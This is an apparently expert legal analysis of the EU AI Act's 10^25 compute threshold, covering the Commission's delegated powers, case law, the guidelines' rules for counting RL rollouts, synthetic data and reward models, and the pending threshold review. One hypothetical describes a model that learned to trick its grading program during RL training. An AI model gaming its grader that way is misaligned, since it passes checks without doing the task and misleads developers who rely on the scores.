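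On that test, 10^25 looks like a technical detail. The political choice was to put stricter duties on the most capable models, and the number is a convenient way to identify them. The Commission's power to move it must still have limits. A threshold of 10^30 would in practice abolish the presumption, and one of 10^20 would cover models that nobody thinks are among the most advanced. The Commission also couldn't turn the presumption into a fixed rule, because Article 52(2) gives developers the right to argue that their model poses no systemic risk.

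A method of measurement can also violate an essential element of a law. An EU directive required labels to inform buyers about energy consumption during use, but the Commission's delegated act on vacuum cleaners prescribed tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that containers don't stay empty in normal use, and that the tests hid the loss of performance in rival machines as their bags filled up. The Court of Justice largely accepted Dyson's reading of the directive in 2017. In 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the delegated act because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive.

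*Dyson v Commission* is the closest precedent for a dispute about counting compute. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. If rollouts made up a third of the compute used to produce a model and the Commission prescribed a method that left them out, a court could ask whether the method still measured what the legislature wanted to know.

### Can the Commission redefine the count?

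The Act defines a floating-point operation, but not the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The only explanation of that phrase is a list of activities in Recital 111, and under the Court's *Nilsson* judgment of 1998 a recital cannot justify departing from the articles. The legal question is therefore whether the Commission's power over "thresholds" in Article 51(3) extends to the phrase, which determines what developers must count.

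Article 51(3) refers to the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the test of high-impact capabilities and the Commission's power to designate models. If the legislature regarded that test as a threshold, then the word "threshold" covers more than 10^25, and it might also cover the description of the compute that developers compare with 10^25. The wording may also simply be a drafting mistake.

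The purpose of the power also suggests that it covers the counting rule. The Commission has to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and a new number can't fully correct for a shift of compute from pre-training to RL. And a number of operations has no meaning until somebody decides which operations to count. On this view, a power to change the threshold but not the counting rule would be incomplete.

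Three features of the text make me-too readings of this kind risky for the Commission. 

Article 51(3) names thresholds, benchmarks and indicators but does not mention computation. The legislature gave the Commission power over measurement in Article 53(5), but tied that power to documentation. The Commission has no power to amend Article 3, which defines a floating-point operation. Article 290 TFEU strengthens the case against a power to redefine training compute, because it requires a law to define the content and scope of a delegated power explicitly, and the word "thresholds" grants such a power implicitly at best.

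Article 53(5) offers another possible route. The compute figure in a developer's documentation and the figure that decides its model's classification are both totals of the operations used to train the model. A developer that reported 1.1 × 10^25 operations in its documentation could hardly tell the Commission that the total for classification was 9 × 10^24. If the Commission prescribed a method for the documentation, most developers would probably use it for classification too.

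This legal argument is weaker than it looks. The Commission may use Article 53(5) only to facilitate compliance with Annex XI, so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". The provision is also in the section on developers' obligations, which is separate from the section on classification rules. Relying on it also leaves a gap for open-source models, because their developers are exempt from the Annex XI documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer of an open model near the threshold would have to classify the model before knowing whether the prescribed method applied to it.

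The Court has also interpreted the verb "detail" narrowly. In *Parliament v Commission*, case C-286/14, from 2016, the Commission could adopt delegated acts "detailing" the priorities for an EU infrastructure fund. The Court held that this power allowed the Commission to supplement the law but not to amend it. The Commission could use a separate act to fill in what the legislature had left open, as long as it respected everything the legislature had already decided. The Court annulled the Commission's act because it amended the law by inserting new text into an annex. If Article 53(5) is read in the same way, the Commission could explain how to estimate the compute used for rollouts, but it could not remove rollouts from a total that the Act describes as cumulative.

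| Possible change | Prospects under Articles 51(3) and 53(5) |
|---|---|
| Raise or lower 10^25 | Clearly within Article 51(3) |
| Prescribe how developers estimate RL compute in their documentation | Clearly within Article 53(5) |
| Confirm that discarded rollouts count | Probably possible, and probably unnecessary, since "cumulative" and Recital 111 already point that way |
| Add a separate threshold for RL compute | Arguable under Article 51(3) |
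| Stop counting synthetic data | Doubtful, since Recital 111 names it |
| Count the compute used to answer customers | Not possible, since it is not used for training |

The narrow reading is probably right, but it would constrain the Commission less than one might expect. In its questions and answers, the Commission said that under Article 51(3) it could, for example, adjust the number or introduce additional thresholds. It did not mention redefining the count, but an additional threshold could achieve much of the same effect. For instance, the Commission could extend the presumption to any model that took more than 10^24 operations of RL, whatever its total. In the example at the start of this discussion, that would catch the model with 1.6 × 10^24 operations of RL even if the Commission had raised the general threshold to 2 × 10^25.

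A developer could still object that the power to amend the listed thresholds does not include creating new ones, and that a threshold on one type of training abandons the cumulative total the legislature chose. The Commission would answer that the original total still applies alongside the new test. Benchmarks carry less legal risk because Article 51(3) explicitly mentions them, though a good benchmark is harder to write than a numerical threshold.

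### From draft to binding law

Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act (European Commission, *Article 97*). The experts advise but do not vote. An April 2016 agreement between the EU institutions governs the consultation. Under its principles, Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts, and their own experts can attend the meetings. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates these principles for the delegated acts it introduces. For the compute threshold, under Recital 111, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, should also engage with scientists, industry and civil society.

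The Commission normally puts a draft delegated act online for four weeks of public comment, under its own lawmaking policy rather than Article 97. The 2016 agreement commits the Commission to an impact assessment where it expects significant economic, environmental or social effects. A new threshold that brought several companies under the stricter duties might well need an assessment, which can take longer to prepare than all the formal steps together.

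After adopting a delegated act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either of them can extend the period by another three months. It can also end early if both tell the Commission that they won't object. Under Article 290, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, which is 361 votes out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both how many governments object and how many people they represent.

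Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. If the Commission raised the threshold and added a benchmark in one act, a Parliament that supported only the benchmark would have to accept both or block both. The Commission therefore has some influence over the outcome through what it chooses to combine in one act.

Suppose the Commission published a draft on 4 January 2027. Public comments would close on 1 February. If the Commission adopted the act and notified the two institutions that same day, which would be remarkably fast, they would have until 1 May to object, or until 1 August with the extension. The process would normally take at least about four months from the published draft to the end of the objection period, or about seven if either institution asked for more time. If both cleared the act early, it could take little more than the four weeks of public comment.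 The Commission would then publish the act in the EU's Official Journal, and the act could set a later date for developers to comply.

Ordinary legislation can sometimes move nearly as quickly as a delegated act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law amended dozens of articles in a little over eight months, but it was unusually urgent because Parliament and the Council wanted to postpone duties that were about to apply. A delegated act still has a political advantage, because it takes effect unless either Parliament or the Council gathers a majority against it, whereas a new law needs both to agree on a text.

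Under Article 97(3), Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after it is published or on a later date that it specifies. Delegated acts already in force remain valid. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament responded by revoking the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until the legislature amended the Act. Revocation only prevents later delegated acts, so it is a poor substitute for objecting to one in time.

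The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the period ends, by about the end of October 2028. The power then continues for another five years, until 2034, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the first period ends, by about the end of April 2029.

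### Must the Commission update the threshold?

In its questions and answers from early 2025, the European Commission wrote that it "may update the threshold". Its later *General FAQ*, which accompanies its guidelines on general-purpose models, says that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The later wording is closer to the Act. Article 51(3) says "shall adopt", while the other three provisions say "is empowered to adopt", and a court would normally assume that the legislature intended the difference. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a 2025 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also calls updating the threshold a "statutory duty".

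If the Commission fails to adopt a delegated act that it is required to adopt, a member state or another EU institution can call on it to act under Article 265 TFEU, and can sue if the Commission has not defined its position within two months. Sweden sued over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. An EU regulation required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for identifying them by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first needed an impact assessment. In *Sweden v Commission*, case T-521/14, the General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had breached a clear, precise and unconditional obligation. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

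The case is less helpful to somebody who wants a new compute threshold, because Article 51(3) has no deadline like the one Sweden could point to. It requires action only "when necessary", and the Commission is the first to assess whether that condition is met. EU courts generally give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions and intervene only when it makes a manifest error. The legislature could have written a firmer duty, as it did in Article 2(13) of the AI Act, which was added by the Digital Omnibus and says the Commission "shall adopt" certain delegated acts on high-risk AI systems by 2 August 2027.

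The Commission would be most vulnerable in court if it had concluded that the threshold was out of date and then did nothing. In 2025 its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, came fairly close to saying the threshold was out of date. He told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably exceeded it, that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the threshold should change over time. But the first observation supports raising the threshold and the second supports lowering it, so a judge could accept that some update was necessary and still be unable to say which one.

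Companies and campaign groups would find it harder than governments to challenge a failure to act. Under Article 265, they can generally do so only if the missing act would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them in a similarly direct way. A general threshold probably doesn't meet that condition. For a developer that thinks 10^25 is too low, it is more practical to argue under Article 52(2) that its own model doesn't belong in the category.

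The duty is binding, but a court could enforce it only in an extreme case. Its main effect is probably political, because it obliges the Commission, whenever Parliament or a national government asks, to explain why no change is necessary.

### The 2026 amendments and the scheduled reviews

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left Articles 51, 52 and 53 unchanged. Its amendments skip from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6). It replaced three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add two new delegated powers to the lists, both about high-risk systems. The new powers have their own five-year term from 27 July 2026. The powers over compute keep their original term from August 2024, and the period for objections is still three months.

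Parliament and the Council reviewed other Commission powers in the same law. They removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, a different type of Commission measure, because they did not consider that step strictly necessary. They also reprinted the list of delegated powers, including Article 51(3), but did not explain what "thresholds" in paragraph 1 means or give the Commission an express power over the count. This omission is weak evidence of what they intended, because the Omnibus was mainly about delaying and simplifying the rules for high-risk systems.

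Article 112, the Act's general review clause, requires a yearly assessment of only the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III, as the European Commission's *Article 112* page shows. The legislature's reason, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 174*, is that changes to these lists affect the Act's scope. The yearly assessment does not cover the compute threshold, although changing it similarly affects who carries the systemic-risk duties.

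For its first yearly assessment, the Commission questioned member states in May and June 2025 but did not publish its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) until 20 May 2026. The Commission called the Act "flexible and future-proof" but did not examine the compute threshold, which was outside the report's scope. Most of the member states that replied thought it too early to change either list because they had little experience with the rules. They could make the same argument about the threshold, since the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

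By 2 August 2028, the Commission must assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and how well the supervision system works. Its report on the delegated powers is due around the end of October 2028, the first fixed date by which it must account for how it has used Article 51(3). By 2 August 2029, it must evaluate the whole Act, which is the first scheduled review broad enough to include Article 51.

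The Commission doesn't have to wait for any of these dates to propose changes. Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments to the Act "if necessary", taking technological developments into account. Proposing an amendment would be the legally safe way to remove synthetic data from the count, or to give an RL operation more weight than a pre-training operation. Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the new definition.

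## Revising the count through Commission guidelines

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives developers a working definition of training compute under the AI Act. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for these models began to apply. It didn't need a delegated act or a new law to write the definition. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on how to apply the Act. Parliament and the Council don't vote on guidelines and can't block them, so the Commission can change the annex on its own.

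### One model can have two totals

Under paragraph 118 of the guidelines, "training compute" has two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount used to train the model. A developer checking whether its model has crossed 10^25 must also use the cumulative amount, so it can't assume its model is ordinary and use the narrower count.

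The narrower total matters for a lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act gives no number of operations for this, so the Commission chose an indicative one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. In the earlier example of a model just under the EU's 10^25 threshold, the narrower total would be about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and the cumulative total would be at least 1.06 × 10^25 if discarded rollouts count.

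### What developers must include

Paragraph 119 gives a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought it could not feasibly list every activity, because training methods are so varied and change so quickly. Paragraphs 120 to 122 cover particular cases.

| Compute used to | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
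| Update the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Train other models whose weights (parameters) the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluate the model, or attack it to find weaknesses, purely for diagnosis | No |
| Run experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |
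| Train the parent model (the teacher) in distillation | No |
| Train a reward model, or a value function that predicts how well an attempt will turn out | No |
| Repeat calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission adds that the list of exclusions "may change as technology evolves".

Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to make the selection. But it can leave out a failed experiment in synthetic data generation if it discards the results. Suppose a developer runs RL for two weeks, discovers that the model has learned to trick the grading program, deletes the result and starts again with a better grader. The compute for those two weeks doesn't count, because only the researchers learned anything from them. If the developer keeps some of the rollouts and trains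 the next version on them, the compute for generating the whole batch probably counts.

The exclusion for public synthetic data exists because developers often can't tell it apart from other public data. But its wording also seems to cover synthetic data that a developer publishes itself. In the earlier example, none of the 2 × 10^24 operations used to generate synthetic data would count once the text was online. A leading lab probably wouldn't publish its most valuable synthetic data, because rivals could train on it too. The exclusion also fits poorly with Recital 111, which doesn't distinguish between public and private synthetic data.

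The annex's treatment of distillation largely matches Erben and colleagues' proposal, with the teacher model's non-public outputs counted as synthetic data. The loophole for unreleased teacher models therefore remains.

### Rollouts and reward models

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning or rollouts, but rollouts fit the description in paragraph 120 because a model generates them, the public can't see them and the developer uses them for training. Discarded rollouts therefore count in the same way as discarded samples, and the general rule in paragraph 119 supports this conclusion. I would be surprised if the AI Office took a different view, but a developer has to rely on analogy here, even though rollouts may be the largest part of its training compute after pre-training.

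The annex is less clear about reward models. It excludes the compute used to train a reward model, but its list of exclusions does not mention the compute a developer then needs to grade rollouts with it. Grading should count under the general rule. It is not purely diagnostic, because the scores determine how the model being trained changes. In the earlier example, grading took 10^24 operations, as much as generating the rollouts, so a developer that read the exclusion as covering grading would leave out a substantial amount.

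The guidelines also directly conflict on how to count compute when a developer trains a single model both to answer questions and to grade answers. Paragraph 119 includes any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which covers the training to grade. Paragraph 122 excludes the training of a reward model, even when the reward model is the same model as the one being assessed.

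The formulas in the annex suit pre-training better than RL. To estimate compute from a model's design, the developer multiplies the number of forward passes (runs of the model) by the operations in a full pass, which includes the backward calculation. Generating a rollout involves no backward calculation, so a developer that followed this formula literally would overstate the compute for rollouts threefold, counting 3 × 10^24 instead of 10^24 in the example. The developer doesn't have to use the formula, because paragraph 123 allows any method that is accurate enough.

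### How much the 30% margin covers

An estimate is "accurate enough" if, in the developer's best judgement, the actual total is within 30% of it. A developer that reports just under 10^25 operations may therefore have used anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

This margin is about as wide as the whole disagreement over RL in the earlier example, where counting everything, including grading, gave a total 29% higher than counting only pre-training. So a developer could leave out every RL operation and still be within the margin.

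The Commission presumably didn't intend this. It says it allows the margin because compute is hard to estimate precisely, for instance before training is complete, and it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office should therefore be able to see an omission if it asks for the documents. The margin also applies only to the estimate. Under Article 51(2) of the Act, the presumption of systemic risk depends on the compute actually used, and guidelines can't change that.

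As RL's share of training compute grows, leaving out rollout generation causes a larger error, which the margin may not cover. Suppose a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training and, as in the example, trains on a fifth of its rollout tokens. Leaving out rollout generation would then make the true total 45% higher than the reported one. If the developer still trains on a fifth of its rollout tokens, the omission exceeds the margin once RL passes about 37% of all training compute.

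Errors in estimating from hardware can be larger still. In *Thomson* (2026), a technical report, a developer applied both of the annex's methods to its own models and estimated that training the larger one took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. If the developer had assumed that its chips ran at 30% of their rated speed throughout, the estimate would have been lower by a factor of 2.2. It instead used a separate percentage for each stage, measured while training the smaller model, including 85% for continued pre-training and 56% for one stage of RL.

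Those percentages are far above the ranges that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training and RL, possibly because "utilisation" has two common meanings. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, whereas the annex's formula requires the share of its rated speed that the chip reaches. The Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without saying which it means. The ambiguity makes no difference to a model at a twentieth of the threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to 10^25 is counted as above it.

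### What changed between April and July 2025

The Commission revised much of this before it published the final text. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* opened on 22 April 2025 and closed a month later. The Commission showed a later draft to the member states on 30 June and published the guidelines on 18 July.

| Subject | April consultation | July guidelines |
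|---|---|---|
| General rule | Count activities that are part of training or feed directly into it | Count all compute that contributes to capabilities, with exclusions |
| Reinforcement learning | RL from human feedback given as an example of what counts | Not mentioned in the annex |
| Synthetic data | Counts; reasonable estimates allowed where exact figures are impractical | Counts if private, including discarded samples; public data excluded |
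| Accepted error | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% overall |
| Indicative threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| When a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties | Above about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk | Above a third of the original model's training compute |

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the indicative threshold rose tenfold because the Commission changed its examples. In April, the Commission had based the number on four models with roughly one billion parameters, one of which took only 3 × 10^21 operations to train. It later decided that models trained by academic groups and non-profits for research were unrepresentative and removed them. The eight models in the final annex range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The reason is sensible, but the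 change removed a class of small models from the indicative range without a vote by any legislature.

The new rule on modifications matters more for RL, because it lets a company do a great deal of RL on someone else's large model before becoming responsible for the result. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^24 operations of RL. Under the April text, the company would have taken on the duties for models with systemic risk. Under the July rule, it would take on those duties only if it added more than 2 × 10^25 operations, which the European Commission describes as a high threshold.

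The AI Office had also written in April that pre-training still made up the "vast majority" of training compute for the most advanced models. That assumption helps explain why the counting rule deals with reinforcement learning only indirectly.

The whole process took 87 days. A delegated act needs about four months from the published draft, so guidelines save only about a month. The Commission could make a minor correction faster, since Article 96 doesn't require a public consultation. But a revision could also take longer, because it has no deadline like the one in August 2025, when the duties began to apply.

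### The review clause, and what has happened since

Under paragraph 116, the Commission will review the guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary". The reasons for a review can be developers' practical experience, enforcement experience, judgments of the Court of Justice, or changes in technology, society or the market. The Commission may then amend or withdraw the guidelines. It invites companies, national authorities, researchers and civil society to contribute when it consults, but paragraph 116 gives none of them the power to start a review.

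The guidelines also have no fixed date for revision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the independent experts who worked on the Code of Practice wanted both documents reviewed regularly against the capabilities of the most advanced models. In *EU Commission* (2025), Orrick also expected the guidelines to keep evolving.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after publication. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the July 2025 version. Some legal commentary gives misleading later dates. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates the enactment to November 2025, which probably refers to formal adoption, because in July the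 Commission had approved only the content of a draft. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold and doesn't identify any change to the count.

The Commission is only beginning to gain experience from enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's power to impose fines began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission asks, developers' answers could show how they treat rollouts and grading when they count compute.

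The technology changed earlier. xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with a very large reinforcement learning run, in the same month that the Commission published the guidelines. The Commission could reasonably have started a review for that reason alone.

### How far the guidelines bind anyone

In paragraph 9 of the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that they don't bind developers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also says it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission alone enforces these duties, and it can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores the annex therefore risks a fine that it would have to overturn in court.

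The guidelines constrain the Commission more than their status suggests. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission*, a 2005 case about a pipe manufacturers' cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines, and must justify any departure from them in an individual case. If a developer left the compute used to train its reward model out of its count, as paragraph 122 allows, the Commission could hardly fine it for that. A fine under the AI Act also requires intent or negligence, which would be hard to prove against a developer that had followed the official method.

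This protection doesn't prevent the Commission from changing its guidelines. In the same case, the Court let it apply new guidelines on fines to conduct that predated them, because the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. Developers would struggle to argue that a new counting rule was unforeseeable, because the existing one comes with a warning that it may change. But the case concerned the size of fines, and a court might give more protection to a developer whose model became subject to new duties after its release.

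Following the annex also would not protect a developer if the Court disagreed with the Commission. If the Court decided that public synthetic data counts because Recital 111 makes no exception for it, a model that had stayed under 10^25 only because the annex excluded such data would have been over the threshold all along. The developer might avoid a fine but would still have to carry out the duties for models with systemic risk.

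### The case for soft law and the case against it

Lawyers call instruments like these guidelines soft law, because they influence behaviour without binding anyone directly. They suit a counting rule in some ways. The rule must settle details, such as whether repeated calculations count, that Parliament and governments have little reason to negotiate. Mistakes are also likely and fairly easy to correct. In April 2025, for example, the AI Office described mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a case of combining several smaller models. Developers usually train such a model as a single system, and the Commission dropped the example from the final annex.

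The main objection is that the details of the counting rule determine who has legal duties. The Commission writes the rule, investigates developers under it and imposes the fines, and Parliament can't object as it could to a delegated act. In 2018 the Court of Justice refused to examine Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation had no binding effects. A developer that disagrees with the annex would probably face the same obstacle and have to wait for a decision about its own model before it could sue.

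Soft law also makes it easy for the Commission to do nothing. Article 51(3) obliges it to update the threshold when necessary, but it can largely choose when to conduct a review under paragraph 116. The gaps on RL have remained since July 2025, although a few sentences would close most of them. The Commission could state that rollouts count as synthetic data, that running a reward model counts even though training it does not, and that the 30% margin covers uncertainty but not deliberate omissions. It could make the same points binding for developers' documentation through a delegated act under Article 53(5), but guidelines would also apply directly to the 10^25 threshold.

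## The EU's pending decision on the 10^25 threshold

In early December 2026 the EU's threshold was still 10^25 operations, which negotiators had agreed three years earlier. By then technology companies and the French and German governments had pressed for a higher threshold, and a study for the Commission's research service had recommended one. The Commission had included the question in its planned work for 2026, but it does not appear to have published a draft delegated act. This is the only practical test so far of the Commission's power under Article 51(3).

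### Requests for a higher number

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, responds to the AI Office's consultation of spring 2025. It asks the Commission to speed up a delegated act and raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. It argues that at 10^25 the Act would cover less capable models than the legislature intended.

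The date was unrealistic, because even if the Commission had published a draft on 22 April, the day the consultation opened, the act would not normally have cleared until around 20 August.

The paper also recommends that the Commission stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, because developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. In its July guidelines, the Commission instead included the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples that developers discard.

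Another request was to allow capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. If developers could choose, they would presumably use the tests only when the results kept their models out of the category. Under the paper's proposal, a modified version of a large model would pass if it scored no higher than the original in a majority of benchmark categories. The paper suggests six categories, so a modified model could get much better at two, such as software engineering and acting autonomously, and still pass.

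Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July 2025 that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebutting it. Such a mechanism would make an imprecise threshold less harmful by giving developers of harmless models a workable way to contest it.

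The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at the AI Board on 18 September. It preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of digital law, since it could change the number by delegated act. A study followed in the autumn rather than a draft act.

### What the JRC study recommends

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, published the study in October 2025. Erben and colleagues, four outside researchers, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The JRC's editors write that readers should not take the recommendations as the Commission's position, and according to the study, its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

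Their aim is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As algorithms improve, a compute threshold becomes a poor measure of a fixed level of ability, but it can still identify the largest current models for a regulator to examine closely. The right threshold depends on which risks the law is meant to address, how many assessments the regulator can manage and what the duties cost developers.

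Several developments would push the number up or down:

| Development | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms become more efficient | Down | The same ability takes less compute |
| Society adapts | Up | Better defences make a given ability less dangerous |
| The regulator has few assessors | Up | Each assessment takes expert time |
| The largest training runs keep growing | Up | More and more models pass a fixed number |
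| Evaluations keep finding little risk | Up | The threshold is more cautious than it needs to be |

Erben and colleagues want the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year with help from technical experts. The review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and evidence of more efficient algorithms. Training compute at the frontier was growing four- to fivefold a year, or roughly doubling every six months, so the authority would have to set a threshold that still worked at the end of each six-month period. Because training a model takes two to six months, Erben and colleagues also want the authority to publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers aren't surprised by a rule change halfway through a run.

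This schedule fits EU procedure badly. A delegated act takes about four to seven months, so if every review changed the threshold, each new threshold would take effect at about the time the next review began.

Evidence on algorithms is also hard to get, because measuring efficiency at the frontier requires repeating very expensive training runs while changing one ingredient at a time. One question in the study is whether the authorities could set aside resources for such experiments. Without the experiments, a reviewer would have to extrapolate from much smaller models.

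The study compares three approaches: fixed reviews, a threshold tied to the largest known training run, and continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment because the body's staff would build up expertise and notice trends between reviews. This approach would be less predictable for developers, since a model could come under the stricter duties at short notice. All three approaches also give companies a reason to time their disclosures. A lab that wanted a higher threshold could announce an enormous training run just before a decision. The preference for continuous assessment is slightly at odds with the call for two reviews a year, but a permanent body could run the reviews and call an extra one after a breakthrough.

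Compute thresholds could fail if developers keep reusing the same base models and improving them with post-training that takes little compute. Capability would then rise without the count rising, and a much lower threshold would capture many ordinary models without identifying the leading ones. The study found no sign of this in 2025. That assessment was generous to the thresholds, given how much o1 had improved with little extra training compute. Labs have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the total will reflect some of the gain if the counting rule includes that compute.

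The other danger is that algorithms improve faster than training compute grows. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold, perhaps with a cut-off date to exempt older models. Erben and colleagues treat lowering it as a last resort. They point out that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can still designate a capable model that falls below it.

### From the omnibus to enforcement

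The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, but it did not change the compute threshold. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold", as Armangau reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. A delegated act would normally have been faster, but the Commission would have had to decide to start one, whereas the omnibus was already under way.

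In February 2026 the threshold reached the Commission's agenda. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, which does not commit the Commission to changing it. The Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, though it was uncertain whether that ruled them out for 2026. If these are the Annex XIII criteria for designating single models, the Commission had decided to review the threshold before the main alternative to it.

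The first item on the list was an implementing act on how the Commission would investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission published a draft dated 12 March, took comments until 9 April and planned to adopt the act by the end of June, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

On the day the comment period closed, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. Observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The Commission moved faster on its procedure for fines because it needed one by August, when its powers began, while Article 51(3) sets no date for a new threshold.

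Parliament and the Council then adopted the omnibus without changing Article 51. The duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review noted. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It therefore began enforcement with the 10^25 threshold from 2023.

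The AI Office is already applying the current category of models with systemic risk. In its first requests for information, on 24 August, it asked developers of these models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Those duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft.

The decision made no visible progress in the autumn. The Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, met on 16 November, and the AI Board met on 18 November to review recent technological developments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no discussion of the threshold at either meeting. The AI Act Service Desk still displayed 10^25 on 23 November. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027.

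Uuk also reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, and that three civil society groups had written to EU leaders calling for full enforcement. The groups argued that systemic risk had risen sharply during 2026 as the latest models became dangerously capable at cyberattacks. With this change in the politics, a tenfold increase in the threshold would probably be harder to defend now than in the summer of 2025.

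### How many models are above each number

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. This count is a minimum and probably omits many newer models, since Epoch AI describes Google's video generator Veo 2, from December 2024, as recent. Epoch AI also had to infer that some of the 33 reached 10^25. Where a company had published neither the size of the model and dataset nor the hardware, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For image and video models, which have no standard benchmarks, it looked at users' preferences and the developer's computing resources.

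The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI has not published a comparable count for 10^26, but it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections include only models that meet its notability criteria, so the true totals could be higher.

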